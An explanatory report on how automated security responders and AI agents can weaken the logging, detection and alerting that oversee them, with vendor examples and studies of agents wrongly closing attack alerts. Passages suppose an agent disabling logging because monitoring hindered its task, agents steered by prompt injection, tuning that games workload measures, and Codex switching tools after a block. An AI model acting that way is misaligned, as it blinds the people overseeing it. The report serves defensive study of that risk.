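# Risks of giving automated security responders control over logging and alerting

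## What do automated security responders do, and what can they change?

An automated security responder is a program that acts on signs of a cyberattack. It may lock an account, cut a computer off from the network or close an alert that looks harmless, often before anyone has seen the evidence. For most of their history, these programs followed fixed scripts. Security companies now also sell AI agents for this work, which are language models that choose and carry out their own steps using software tools. Microsoft introduced one for phishing reports in March 2025, and by 2026 Google, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Splunk and SentinelOne had their own.

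A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, usually runs the responders. It relies on logs and alerts to monitor both the organisation's systems and the responders, which often have permission to change some of those logs and alerts.

### From a stolen password to a locked account

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an attacker tries a few common passwords against every account at a company (password spraying), and one of them opens a payroll clerk's account. The company's sign-in service logs the account, time, network address and result of each attempt. Nobody is reading the log, which now contains several hundred failures and one success.

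A forwarding program copies the entries to the company's SIEM (security information and event management) platform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide for practitioners from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, describes a SIEM as a platform that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. The company's SIEM has detection rules, each of which raises an alert when log data meet its condition. The entries match a rule that looks for failed sign-ins to many accounts from a single address, followed by a successful one, and an alert appears in the SOC's queue.

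By then the attacker has used the clerk's account to start a program on a company laptop. Endpoint security software, which runs on each laptop and server, records the programs that start there and can stop them or disconnect the machine. Its records also go to the SIEM, which now shows a second alert.

An analyst could now respond by hand, but many companies use a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform to carry out the steps automatically. The platform follows a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people wrote in advance. The playbook for this attack might look up the suspicious address, end the clerk's open sessions, lock the account, have the endpoint software isolate the laptop and open a ticket. Locking the account and isolating the laptop are forms of containment, actions meant to stop an attack from spreading. When the analyst arrives, the account is already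 locked, and the audit log, which records who or what took each action, shows that the playbook locked it.

### The monitoring path and who controls it

Information about the attacker's guesses passed through five stages before it reached the analyst's screen: recording, collection, storage, detection and alerting. These stages form the monitoring path. In a large organisation, different people tend to control each stage.

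Each system records its own events, and its administrators choose which ones to log. Platform engineers normally run collection, which copies log entries to a central place. Gaps in collection are easy to create. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and sign-ins), leaving a blind spot for the other two.

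Whoever administers the SIEM or a separate log repository handles storage, and their main decision is how long to keep logs. The Centre suggests, as a starting point, at least a year for administrative and security events and 90 days for informational logs. It also recommends sending logs to the repository before the SIEM, because processing in the SIEM can damage the originals.

Detection engineers write the detection rules and tune them as the network changes. A rule that has stopped working usually produces nothing, just like a working rule when there is nothing to detect. Alerting determines what reaches a person, and how urgently. SOC leads and analysts control alerting, partly through suppression, a setting that stops chosen alerts from being raised or shown.

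Under the Australian guidance, one System Owner is accountable for the platform and oversees and authorises changes to it, and any departure from the baseline logging requirements should go through an agreed approval mechanism. Smaller companies rarely have such clear arrangements. One administrator may control all five stages, and a responder that runs under that administrator's account has the same control.

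### Fixed steps and chosen steps

A playbook's permissions are easy to work out because someone can read its steps and grant what they require. In the clerk's case, the playbook needs permission to read the alert, query an address database, end sessions, lock an account, isolate a machine and write a ticket. If no step edits a detection rule, it needs no permission to edit one. The playbook may still run against the wrong person, but its actions are known in advance.

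Unlike a playbook, an AI agent chooses which actions to take. In Palo Alto Networks' AgentiX product, administrators assign each agent a set of actions, and the agent chooses the most relevant ones for a request, according to the company's documentation. According to *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX*, the platform turns existing playbooks, scripts and commands into actions, and agents combine them into plans of several steps. Because the agent chooses its actions for each request, its permissions have to cover everything it might need. An agent with 50 actions can arrange them into 125,000 three-step sequences if actions can repeat, and nobody can review all of those in advance as they would a playbook.

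Lazer, Aryal and colleagues rank AI systems by this kind of freedom in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Their scale runs from level 0, where a system gives a single fixed answer, to level 4, where it plans and learns continuously. They rate the security risk as moderate at level 2, where a system uses tools under preset logic, and high at level 3, where it plans, acts and reflects with little oversight.

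A fixed list of tools limits what a model can do. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, points out that a model cannot disable a firewall rule if nobody has given it a tool for doing so. But the list does not ensure that the model chooses well among the permitted tools. The model can misread the evidence and make a well-formed request that is wrong for the case.

Many products combine the two designs. The agent investigates and gives a verdict, which starts a playbook. The agent itself may have almost no permissions, but its verdict can trigger any action the playbook is allowed to take. Anyone assessing such a system has to count both sets of permissions.

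### Which permissions reach the monitoring path

The table shows how six common permissions can affect the five stages. "Direct" means the permission exists to change that stage. "Side effect" means the permission can affect the stage if the target is part of the monitoring system, or if the action also cuts off a log source.

| Permission | Recording | Collection | Storage | Detection | Alerting |
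|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | – | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| Lock an account | – | Side effect | – | – | Side effect |
| Block an address | – | Side effect | – | – | Side effect |
| Edit a detection rule | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |
| Close an alert | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Change log settings | Direct | Direct | Direct | – | – |

Isolating the clerk's laptop is ordinary containment, but cutting all its connections would also stop its logs from arriving. Microsoft's software avoids part of this problem by keeping automatically isolated devices connected to the security services needed for investigation. Locking an account can interrupt log collection if a log forwarder signs in with that account, and can interfere with alerting if the account belongs to an analyst. Blocking an address can cut off a log server or the service that sends notifications.

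Editing a detection rule directly affects alerting as well as detection because a rule often includes its own severity and suppression settings. Closing an alert does not change the underlying logs, but it removes the alert from the open queue, and few analysts review closed alerts without a reason.

### What products on sale in 2026 do without approval

Closing alerts is the most clearly documented action that automated responders take. The Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent runs whenever a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts it classifies as false positives, meaning no real attack is behind them, without asking anyone, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as real. The function is generally available for phishing reports that users submit and in preview for some identity and cloud alerts.

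That preview set includes password spraying and the account compromise that follows it, so the agent could close the clerk's case before an analyst opened it. It also includes alerts for possible log tampering and for disabled security tools in containers (packaged applications that run in the cloud), where a responder judges evidence that someone has interfered with monitoring.

Splunk's documentation is unclear about what its AI SOC analyst agent can change. Administrators can allow the agent to close findings that it identifies as benign, but Splunk also writes in the same document that the agent never changes any fields on a user's behalf. The second statement may describe the agent's default settings, but Splunk does not explain.

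CrowdStrike's triage agent produces a verdict, a confidence score and a recommendation, and each customer's criteria and playbooks determine whether an alert is closed. The company reports over 98% agreement between the agent and its own managed-service analysts. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that by default investigates alerts automatically and gives a verdict, but the document doesn't mention closing them. But Google executives Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) write in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that the agent can help automate alert closure and remediation, and that it has investigated over 5 million alerts.

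Agents have less freedom to change detection rules, at least according to vendor documentation. Google's rule-writing agent, which is in preview, only produces drafts. Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* says a person has to review the text and create the rule by hand. Another version of that document lists permissions for managing rules and parsers among the requirements, which leaves open whether the account behind the agent could install a rule another way. CrowdStrike's *Unleash mission-ready agents* describes one agent that "recommends and tunes" detection rules and another that builds the pipelines that bring in log data, so the second agent works at the collection stage. The document does not state whether a tuned rule goes live before a person approves it.

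Microsoft has an agent that creates new alerts by itself. This is a safer permission to grant, because a bad alert wastes an analyst's time but doesn't directly hide anything. Customers can also set their own limits. According to a Google Cloud community guide, some larger enterprises under strict auditing turn off rule editing in the SIEM and require review and approval for every change.

Security tools already commonly contain threats without human approval, and much of this does not depend on a language model agent. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature can suspend a user account, contain an IP address and, in preview, isolate a device. Microsoft recommends the setting under which Defender remediates threats automatically, but even the "Semi" level lets attack disruption act without manual approval. Customers can exempt particular users, devices and IP addresses, although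 Microsoft advises against this in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Staff can reverse actions from a central list.

Blackpoint Cyber's AI agent is generally available and autonomously contains high-confidence identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). SentinelOne lets the customer decide whether a verdict triggers an automated response or prompts an analyst. Splunk's customers can mark each response action "Automatic run" or "Approval required". Google's version, which combines agents with fixed playbooks, is in preview.

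Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* states that sensitive actions "never run automatically". The company's *Manage actions*, which covers the same assistant in its XSIAM product, lists isolating an endpoint and revoking a user's access as examples of operations that need approval. However, customers can change a built-in action from sensitive to non-sensitive, so an administrator can remove the default approval requirement.

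### Where the documentation is thin

Microsoft publishes the most precise list of permissions. Its triage agent needs two kinds of read access and the right to manage alerts when it handles identity and cloud alerts. For email, it also needs to read message data and content. None of these permissions covers log settings or detection rules. But the list is a minimum, and a customer can instead attach the agent to an existing user account, which gives it all of that account's permissions. Microsoft advises that staff who monitor the agent have permissions equal to or higher than the agent's.

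Splunk gives no fixed list of its agent's permissions, because the agent inherits them from the customer's SOAR platform. When someone installs a new connector (the link to another product, such as a firewall), Splunk automatically adds it to the agent's pre-selected connectors. A routine installation can therefore extend the agent's reach without anyone deciding to do so. CrowdStrike mentions role-based access controls and audit-ready logs in its catalogue but does not specify what each agent may change. Elastic, which makes a rival SIEM, says that AI coding agents used in security work often run with the full permissions of the user who started them and can reach detection logic and response actions.

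*Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) presents a Microsoft engineer's reference design, which is a proposal and not a product, for authorising actions outside the model. Agents would investigate and recommend actions, a fixed policy would authorise each one from an approved list, and a person would sign off high-impact steps.

Vendors also differ in how they handle audit logs of their agents' own actions. Palo Alto Networks saves every agent action in an audit dataset, along with the user who invoked it. Microsoft records its triage agent's actions in Purview, its compliance product. But Scalzi (2026) notes in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that Defender's threat detection for AI agents does not cover Security Copilot, the product family that includes the triage agent. A SOC can bring the Purview records into its SIEM through a separate connector. For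 Google's triage agent, an administrator has to turn on audit logging.

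## How can a responder weaken the monitoring that oversees it?

If an agent closes a real alert or a playbook locks the wrong account, no one notices until the evidence passes through the monitoring pipeline. Ordinary response work can damage every stage of that pipeline, often unintentionally.

### What each stage can lose

Rebuilding a compromised computer from a clean copy is a good way to remove an attacker's program, but it also erases the computer's own records. In the payroll clerk's case, the endpoint software has already sent its records to the SIEM. Rebuilding the laptop would still erase the contents of its memory, its open network connections, any event logs the company doesn't forward, and local traces of what the responder did there.

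The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written jointly by the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, lists acting against an attacker before collecting logs and other traces as a common mistake in incident handling. It also recommends rebuilding compromised machines, but warns about making that mistake. A playbook that rebuilds a laptop two minutes after an alert would follow the recommendation but ignore the warning. Waiting, however, gives the attacker time to spread. SANS, a security training organisation, cites a CrowdStrike figure of 48 minutes for the average time an attacker takes to move beyond the first computer.

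Isolating a machine leaves its records in place but can stop their collection. *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* (amibarayev, 2025), a post on Microsoft's product blog, explains that full isolation allows only essential communication with the Defender software. Palo Alto Networks' *Isolate an endpoint* describes a similar design, with an exception for the company's own cloud. Both vendors still receive their own records, but a separate program that forwards, say, a database's logs to another company's SIEM would be cut off. Microsoft's customers can exempt such programs in a selective mode, though every exemption weakens the isolation.

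A responder can stop a SIEM from receiving a company's sign-in log by deactivating one user account. Many companies manage sign-ins through Okta, and a SIEM can collect Okta's log with an API token, a key that lets one program use another. According to Okta's *Create an API token*, deactivating a user account also removes any token that the account created. CybrHawk, a SIEM vendor, therefore tells customers that the token's creator must remain active for collection to continue. Suppose the engineer who set up the feed falls for a phishing email and a playbook deactivates their account. This is the right response, but the SIEM no longer receives the sign-in log for the whole company, including the record of what the playbook does to other Okta accounts. Okta advises customers to create tokens from a service account that nobody will deactivate, but this only helps if the responder has instructions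 to leave that account alone.

Organisations usually discard stored logs to save money. Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, identifies log tables that nobody has used for 30 days. Microsoft recommends either turning on detection rules for such a table or cutting its cost, by moving it to long-term retention or by stopping collection and removing it. Sentinel excludes some tables from these recommendations, including those that feed its behaviour analytics, and Microsoft advises customers to check first whether they need the data for compliance. A responder with permission to change log settings could make any of these changes.

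Thirty days without use is weak evidence that a log is useless, because investigators often need logs from a period when nobody suspected an attack. Intruders stole student and teacher data from PowerSchool, a maker of school software, in December 2024. SecurityWeek reported that someone had used the same stolen credentials in August and September, but the available logs did not go back far enough to show whether that person had also reached the data. SecurityWeek did not attribute the missing logs to an automated responder. CISA (2020), the American agency that co-wrote the advisory, recommends keeping critical logs for at least one year, as does the Australian guidance, while Microsoft keeps some Defender tables available for analysis for only 30 days by default.

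At the detection stage, a small error in an exclusion can hide far more events than intended. Microsoft's guide to handling false positives describes an exception that applies only if a particular network address and a particular user appear in the same alert. But the query printed beneath it keeps an event only if the address and the user are both different from those specified, so it discards every event that matches either one. If the address appeared in 500 events a day and the user in 200, with 20 containing both, the intended exception would hide 20 events and the printed query would hide 680.

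The last stage is alerting, where an agent can close an alert before a person reads it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this by replaying four days of recorded company logs through a working SIEM. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and let the model search the logs before closing each alert or passing it to an analyst. Of the five common agent designs they tried, the best closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst closed 70.2%.

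The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design, which chooses each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Tsegai and colleagues had not removed any logs, but a broken log feed would also produce empty searches, so damage to log collection or storage could lead an agent to close alerts about real attacks.

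These rates may not apply to other agents or attacks. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The agent's design also made a large difference. Using the same model, Tsegai and colleagues built a system that closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. In that system, separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and judge it, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence.

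An agent can also keep an alert from an analyst without closing it. If it condenses a dozen related alerts into one paragraph and leaves out the important one, the analyst has little reason to open that alert. Lowering an alert's severity can have the same result. Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, analysed more than 25 million alerts and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that security tools had labelled low-severity or informational (Williams, 2026, *Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches*).

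### Three causes of the same gap

If records from the clerk's laptop stop arriving at 10:14, the gap looks the same in the SIEM for several possible causes. A playbook may have isolated the laptop because an attacker was using it, making the missing records a side effect of a sound action. An agent may have isolated it after mistaking a software update for an attack. An intruder may have deliberately turned off logging to hide the next step, or the agent may have done so because monitoring interfered with its task.

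When logging is turned off, the audit log can help narrow down the cause, but it is better at recording which account acted than why. If it was the agent's account, the agent may have made a mistake or interfered on purpose, or an intruder may have stolen its credentials or steered it through prompt injection (text planted in data that the model reads). The agent's own explanation doesn't settle the question, since a mistaken or manipulated agent can give a plausible reason.

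Detection rules have the same difficulty. In notes reproduced in Detection.FYI's *Attempt to Revoke Okta API Token*, Elastic warns that its alert for revoked Okta tokens may be a false positive if the revocation was planned or done by an authorised person. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) describes another case, from SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. One rule there raises an alert when someone deletes or disables the scheduled tasks behind certain Windows protections, including Defender. Each Defender upgrade set off the rule by removing and restoring Defender's own tasks, so a maintainer added an exclusion in December 2022. Dhananjeyan and U consider the change sound and proportionate, but the rule gives no condition for reviewing the exclusion.

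The cause matters because it determines what the SOC should do next. If the cause is a side effect, the team can change the playbook so that it collects evidence first or avoids the accounts that log feeds depend on. If the cause is a mistaken judgement, the agent needs better evidence. Vinay describes how an early wrong hypothesis can lead an agent to write a poor query, whose results then reinforce the error. Asking the agent to check its own work may not help. When Tsegai and colleagues had two of their designs review their own verdicts, one corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

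MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, now has a separate category called Defense Impairment. When interference with monitoring is deliberate, the SOC can no longer rely on the responder or its past reports and has to cut off its access. Mistaking interference for an accident would leave the intruder in place, but a team that suspected interference every time a laptop stopped reporting would keep shutting down a responder that was working properly.

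### Why tuning is the hardest case

Other people usually notice when someone rebuilds or isolates a machine. Tuning a detection rule is much less conspicuous, because the rule stays on and still raises alerts for most of the events it covers. Tuning is also legitimate daily work. Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, while 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. SANS found in its 2025 survey that two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts.

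A team with a noisy rule has few good options. It may have no authority to remove the software that sets off the rule. A more precise rule takes time to write and test, and may be impossible if the log contains nothing that separates harmless events from attacks. Lowering the severity leaves the number of alerts unchanged, and deleting the rule gives up the detection. Adding an exclusion for the one harmless program takes little work and keeps most of the rule.

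Undoing an exclusion is harder. Someone has to find out why a colleague added it and whether the reason still holds, and usually nobody has that job. Dhananjeyan and U examined 8,234 changes to the logic of SigmaHQ's rules over nine years. They counted a change as suppression if it enlarged a rule's exclusions without enlarging what the rule covered. They checked this automatic test against labels assigned by hand. Of the changes it flagged, 83% were real suppressions, and it flagged 91% of the real suppressions in the sample.

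Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. They found no sign that maintainers removed exclusions sooner when the affected rule was the only one in the collection that covered an attack technique. Some exclusions are much riskier than others. Among those based on file paths, 64.1% had conditions that an attacker could meet without special privileges.

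Even a careful reviewer can miss an edit that suppresses alerts. In November 2021 a maintainer added a program's file path to an existing list in a rule that detects password theft from a computer's memory, and the rule stopped raising alerts about that program. Its number of conditions and modification date stayed the same. Comparing rule structure does not reveal edits like this, which made up 31% of the suppression in the collection.

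People maintain SigmaHQ for many organisations at once, so these figures don't measure tuning inside a single company or by an AI agent. But a company that uses the collection inherits its exclusions, including those for software it has never installed.

Temporary exceptions avoid some of this accumulation. An analyst can create an automation rule that closes matching incidents and records the reason, instead of editing the Sentinel rule itself. The automation rule expires after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a later time. However, the ready-made procedure exists only in the Azure portal, where Microsoft will stop supporting Sentinel after March 2027. Customers who use the newer Defender portal have to build these rules from scratch.

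### An exclusion that looks like an improvement

A hypothetical rule set raises 1,000 alerts a day. Ten of them flag real attacks, and the rules miss none. A responder then adds an exclusion that hides 900 false alerts and four real ones.

| Measure | Before | After | Visible on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 1,000 | 96 | Yes |
| False alerts | 990 | 90 | Yes |
| Confirmed attacks | 10 | 6 | Yes |
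| Precision (share of alerts that are real) | 1% | 6.25% | Yes |
| Share of attacks caught | 100% | 60% | No |

The dashboard shows only an improvement. Analysts now have less than a tenth of the work, and each alert they open is over six times as likely to be real. Confirmed attacks have fallen, but that could mean there were fewer attacks. To calculate the share of attacks it catches, the SOC would need to know about the four that no longer raise an alert, which it could find only by other means, such as sampling the hidden alerts.

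A more careful exclusion might hide the same 900 false alerts but no real ones. It would leave 100 alerts a day, four more than the harmful exclusion. A responder scored on workload would score better with the harmful exclusion, and one scored on false positives would score the same with either, since both leave 90 false alerts.

Accuracy is not much better as a score. Of the 904 hidden alerts, 900 were false, so the responder was right to hide 99.6% of them. If it had closed all 1,000 alerts, it would still have been right 99% of the time while missing every attack. A figure such as CrowdStrike's 98% agreement between its triage agent and its analysts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alerts were real.

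Ranking the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested by analyst workload alone would be similarly misleading. The design with the lowest workload sent 8.5% of alerts to analysts but wrongly closed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Their improved system wrongly closed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but it would rank lower because it sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts.

An agent can weaken monitoring without any intent to hide alerts. If a team tries several prompts and keeps the one that gives the shortest alert queue, it will tend to pick one that closes alerts too readily. Training a model to shorten the queue would encourage the same behavior. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a published runbook for automated tuning, lists four performance measures, none of which counts missed attacks: the reduction in false positives, the number of rules tuned per week, the share of tuning done automatically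 and how often people reverse a change. The runbook does address the danger in its checklist for human reviewers, which includes checking whether an exclusion creates a blind spot.

### Coding agents and the pressure to suppress

Companies' own use of AI is adding noise to security alerts. Software developers increasingly use coding agents, whose legitimate work includes many things an intruder also does, such as running commands, downloading packages and reading stored passwords. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), a report from Intezer, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from the company's customers. Around 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI tools, mostly coding agents. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

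Fishbein classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as real security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The attacks she found were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none was a compromise caused by a company's own agent. Some of the noise looked very serious. At several customers, for example, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application set off a ransomware alert.

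Fishbein recommends that SOCs start by tuning the noisiest of their older rules. Intezer has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is reasonable for a team that faces false ransomware alerts every day. However, the main risk she found, developers running coding agents with permission checks turned off, was also the largest single source of false positives. A broad exclusion for coding agents would remove much of the noise, but also many of the roughly 4,200 alerts about real risks.

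Intezer's platform automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, although it judged only 79.8% to be benign. It therefore closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, without a benign verdict. Fishbein does not explain the difference, and there may be good reasons for it, such as a customer's instructions. But it shows that the verdict and the decision to close an alert are separate steps, and a SOC needs to check both.

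Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* concludes more cautiously, from one week of data in June 2026, that some rules should keep raising alerts about coding agents because the activity is risky whoever starts it. Sophos had already adjusted one old rule because of these agents. Rules about access to stored credentials accounted for 56.2% of the cases in which its software blocked activity started by a coding agent. In another example, OpenAI's Codex was trying to download a genuine Python installer and, when Sophos blocked its first download tool, switched to another, much as a human intruder would.

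Other companies besides CrowdStrike sell agents for tuning. Anvilogic's *Automated Detection Tuning* advertises agents that watch for noisy rules and recommend changes that customers can apply with a click. Expel's agent proposes new rules and amends existing ones, but *New Ruxie power-up* (Godgart, 2026) explains that the company's analysts must review every rule the agent generates before it goes live.

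Sentinel can also recommend changes to its own rules, based partly on how a customer has responded to past incidents. If an agent handles those incidents, its mistaken closures could count as evidence for an exclusion. Once someone accepts that exclusion, the rule stops raising those alerts, and analysts lose the chance to find the agent's mistake.

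## What have SOAR deployments taught about automating response?

Security teams automated their responses with SOAR platforms for years before vendors sold AI agents for the job. The research firm Gartner coined the term SOAR in 2017, but few researchers have measured how well the platforms work. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022) reported a hands-on trial for the US Navy and could find no earlier one.

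### The Navy's test of six platforms

The trial was the final stage of a competition in which the Navy awarded $750,000 to the best product. *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (Norem, Rice and colleagues, 2021) describes the first stage, in which 19 operators rated 11 products after watching videos made by the vendors. Six products went on to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Bridges and colleagues had built a simulated company network of about 50 virtual machines, with a SIEM, endpoint security software and a ticketing system.

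Of the 24 participants, 21 were Navy analysts from four SOCs and three worked at the laboratory. Their experience ranged from five months to 21 years, and nine had never used a SOAR platform. They followed written procedures for investigations modelled on common SOC work. In one, which took about an hour by hand, they had to decide whether an intrusion alert was real and find the affected machines. In another, which took about 15 minutes by hand, they checked a suspicious file against a public malware-scanning site and told the endpoint software what to do with it.

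Bridges and colleagues ran 68 tests. In each test, one person worked through a set of investigations with one of the platforms or with none. The researchers timed the work, counted how often people switched between windows, and graded the resulting tickets against a model answer. They also asked participants for their opinions in questionnaires and interviews.

### Faster work, poorer tickets

Four of the six platforms clearly cut the average investigation time and also reduced window switching. The other two were no slower than working by hand. The file check became almost instant because a platform could carry out the whole procedure itself.

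Tickets from all six SOAR platforms scored below the manual baseline for accuracy and completeness. The platforms filled in tickets automatically, but the same platform might complete a field in one investigation and leave it empty in the next. People working by hand had to write every entry themselves, and they left out less.

The next shift reads the ticket to learn what happened and what the SOC has already done. In the payroll clerk's case, an incomplete ticket might record that a playbook locked the account but omit the laptop where the attacker started a program. The platform's audit log could still list every step, but a colleague who relied on the ticket might never look for the laptop. The automation would have left an incomplete record of its own work without deleting a log or silencing an alert.

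Bridges and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the automatic entries and didn't correct them. More experienced analysts did not produce noticeably fuller tickets. The researchers expect better configuration and training to solve the problem. Across the tests, faster investigations tended to have better tickets, which supports their view because it means that working faster did not have to make the record worse. But the well-configured platforms produced tickets no more complete than the poorly configured ones, which suggests that configuration is only part of the explanation.

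The researchers also cut the network's internet connection and started a malware playbook on each of the six platforms. Only one platform completed its ticket and displayed warnings about the queries that had failed. Three stalled, one of them without an error message. Another finished with an incorrect result, and the sixth, which was cloud-based, couldn't start the playbook. An analyst would notice a playbook that never started, but could easily mistake the incorrect result for a finished investigation. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they treated empty searches as evidence that nothing was wrong.

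Participants' opinions of the platforms correlated slightly negatively with their measured performance using them. The platform they liked best did far worse on tickets and was mediocre on speed, while the fastest one received middling ratings. Platforms whose playbooks looked well set up at installation also tended to score lower on efficiency. A SOC that chose a product from a demonstration and a staff survey could easily pick the wrong one.

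Analysts named automation as the feature they wanted most before the trial, but after using the platforms, several worried there was too much of it. One asked for a chance to check tickets before closing them, in case the automation had made an error. Three senior analysts tried all six products, and one of their main lessons was that SOAR platforms can automate too much. They preferred a process that gathers evidence automatically and then stops for a person at the steps that need judgement.

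These results have limits. Vendors had 13 working days to prepare, only the last seven in the test network, whereas a real SOC would adjust its playbooks for months. Almost all the participants came from one navy, and only six of the 68 tests measured the manual baseline, so the size of the gap in ticket quality is uncertain. The products date from 2022 or earlier, and the competition's rules keep their names secret, so buyers cannot check how a current product did. The trial also ran on a simulated network, where a mistaken response could not interrupt anyone's work.

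### Disruption and disuse

In May 2025 guidance, which CISA also published as *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured or poorly maintained SOAR platform may mistake regular behaviour for an attack, isolate the user or system involved and disrupt services. For instance, an accounts team that exports thousands of records at the end of the financial year can look much like a thief copying data.

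In a companion document for executives, the Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that automated actions must not impede human responders. A playbook could get in their way by isolating a machine that an investigator is examining remotely. The agencies advise organisations to get a SIEM working accurately before they consider a SOAR platform, because the platform acts on the SIEM's alerts. A false alert that would have taken up ten minutes of an analyst's time can instead lead the platform to lock someone out of their account.

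The agencies also warn that an expensive platform may sit unused if staff distrust automated response or lack the skills to maintain it. Setting one up requires security staff to choose which steps to automate and engineers to design the automation. It may also require developers who can predict how the automation will affect in-house software, and lawyers or compliance specialists. The agencies therefore consider SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations that have no SIEM, have only just set one up or lack an experienced security team.

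This advice is awkward for a small team, which may want automation because it has too few experienced people. The agencies base the advice on their judgement and give no figures for how often automated responses go wrong. The advice does fit the Navy trial, in which several participants thought the platforms would need skilled staff to integrate and maintain them.

### What SOCs automate and what they keep for people

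SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024) surveyed security staff about which processes they had automated. Phishing response was the most common, at 52% of organisations, followed by vulnerability management at 43% and data enrichment (adding background information to an alert) at 42%. Most organisations had put off automating more complex work, such as responding to a breach or configuring cloud security.

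The most commonly automated processes are repetitive and well understood, and enrichment changes nothing outside the ticket. A mistake in phishing response might remove a genuine email, which is usually easier to fix than a wrongly isolated server. Gartner's *SOAR* (2024) concludes that attempts to automate a whole workflow fail more often than attempts to automate single tasks.

Organisations wanted to automate much more. In the SANS Institute's survey, 45% were aiming to automate at least half of their incident response and another 35% at least three-quarters. But 68% named the engineering effort of building and maintaining the automation as one of the hardest parts of SOAR. As reasons for not automating, 42% cited budget, 41% a lack of technical skills and 29% a lack of management support.

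By late 2025 most organisations had automated only part of their response. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, gives these figures:

| Automated response | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Partly automated | 64% | 66% |
| Fully automated | 16% | 13% |
| Respond to confirmed threats within seconds | 8% | 3% |
| Respond to confirmed threats within hours | 33% | 38% |
| Use a SOAR platform for response | 61% | 62% |

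Another 15% had no automated response at all in 2025. Lemon attributes the fall in full automation to caution about false positives and business impact. That is plausible, but with only about 300 survey respondents, a drop of three percentage points could be chance. Fully automated response was most common in large enterprises, at 24% or more, and wholly manual response was found mostly in smaller organisations, which fits the agencies' advice.

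Fixed playbooks were still the main method of linking detection to response, used by 76% of respondents, while 36% used machine learning. About half also connected to systems and ran commands by hand. These categories are broad, so "partly automated" could describe a SOC that only looks up addresses automatically or one that isolates servers without human approval.

The newest SANS survey shows how informally SOCs have adopted AI, though it does not establish how far automated response has spread. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of SOC operations. Another 43% used them outside any defined workflow. Crowley thinks most of this use lacks governance and consistent checks on the output, and he is particularly concerned about analysts trusting results they cannot validate.

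SOCs' performance measures give little warning of bad automation. In the SANS Institute's survey, the most common measure was the average time to respond, which 67% used. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled had been the most reported measure for ten years in a row. A playbook that locks the wrong account within two seconds and leaves its ticket half empty still improves the average response time and may add to the number of incidents handled.

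### From separate product to built-in feature

Gartner's analysts had doubts about SOAR as a separate product before they declared it obsolete. Lawson and Shoard (June 2023) wrote in *Market Guide for Security Orchestration, Automation and Response Solutions* that it was turning into a feature of other security products, especially SIEMs. Customers had found relatively few uses for it, which Lawson and Shoard blamed mainly on immature SOC processes, tight budgets and staffing, and the uneven quality of the interfaces that platforms use to control other tools. Some of the popular uses, such as sorting the suspicious emails that employees report, had become standard functions of email security products.

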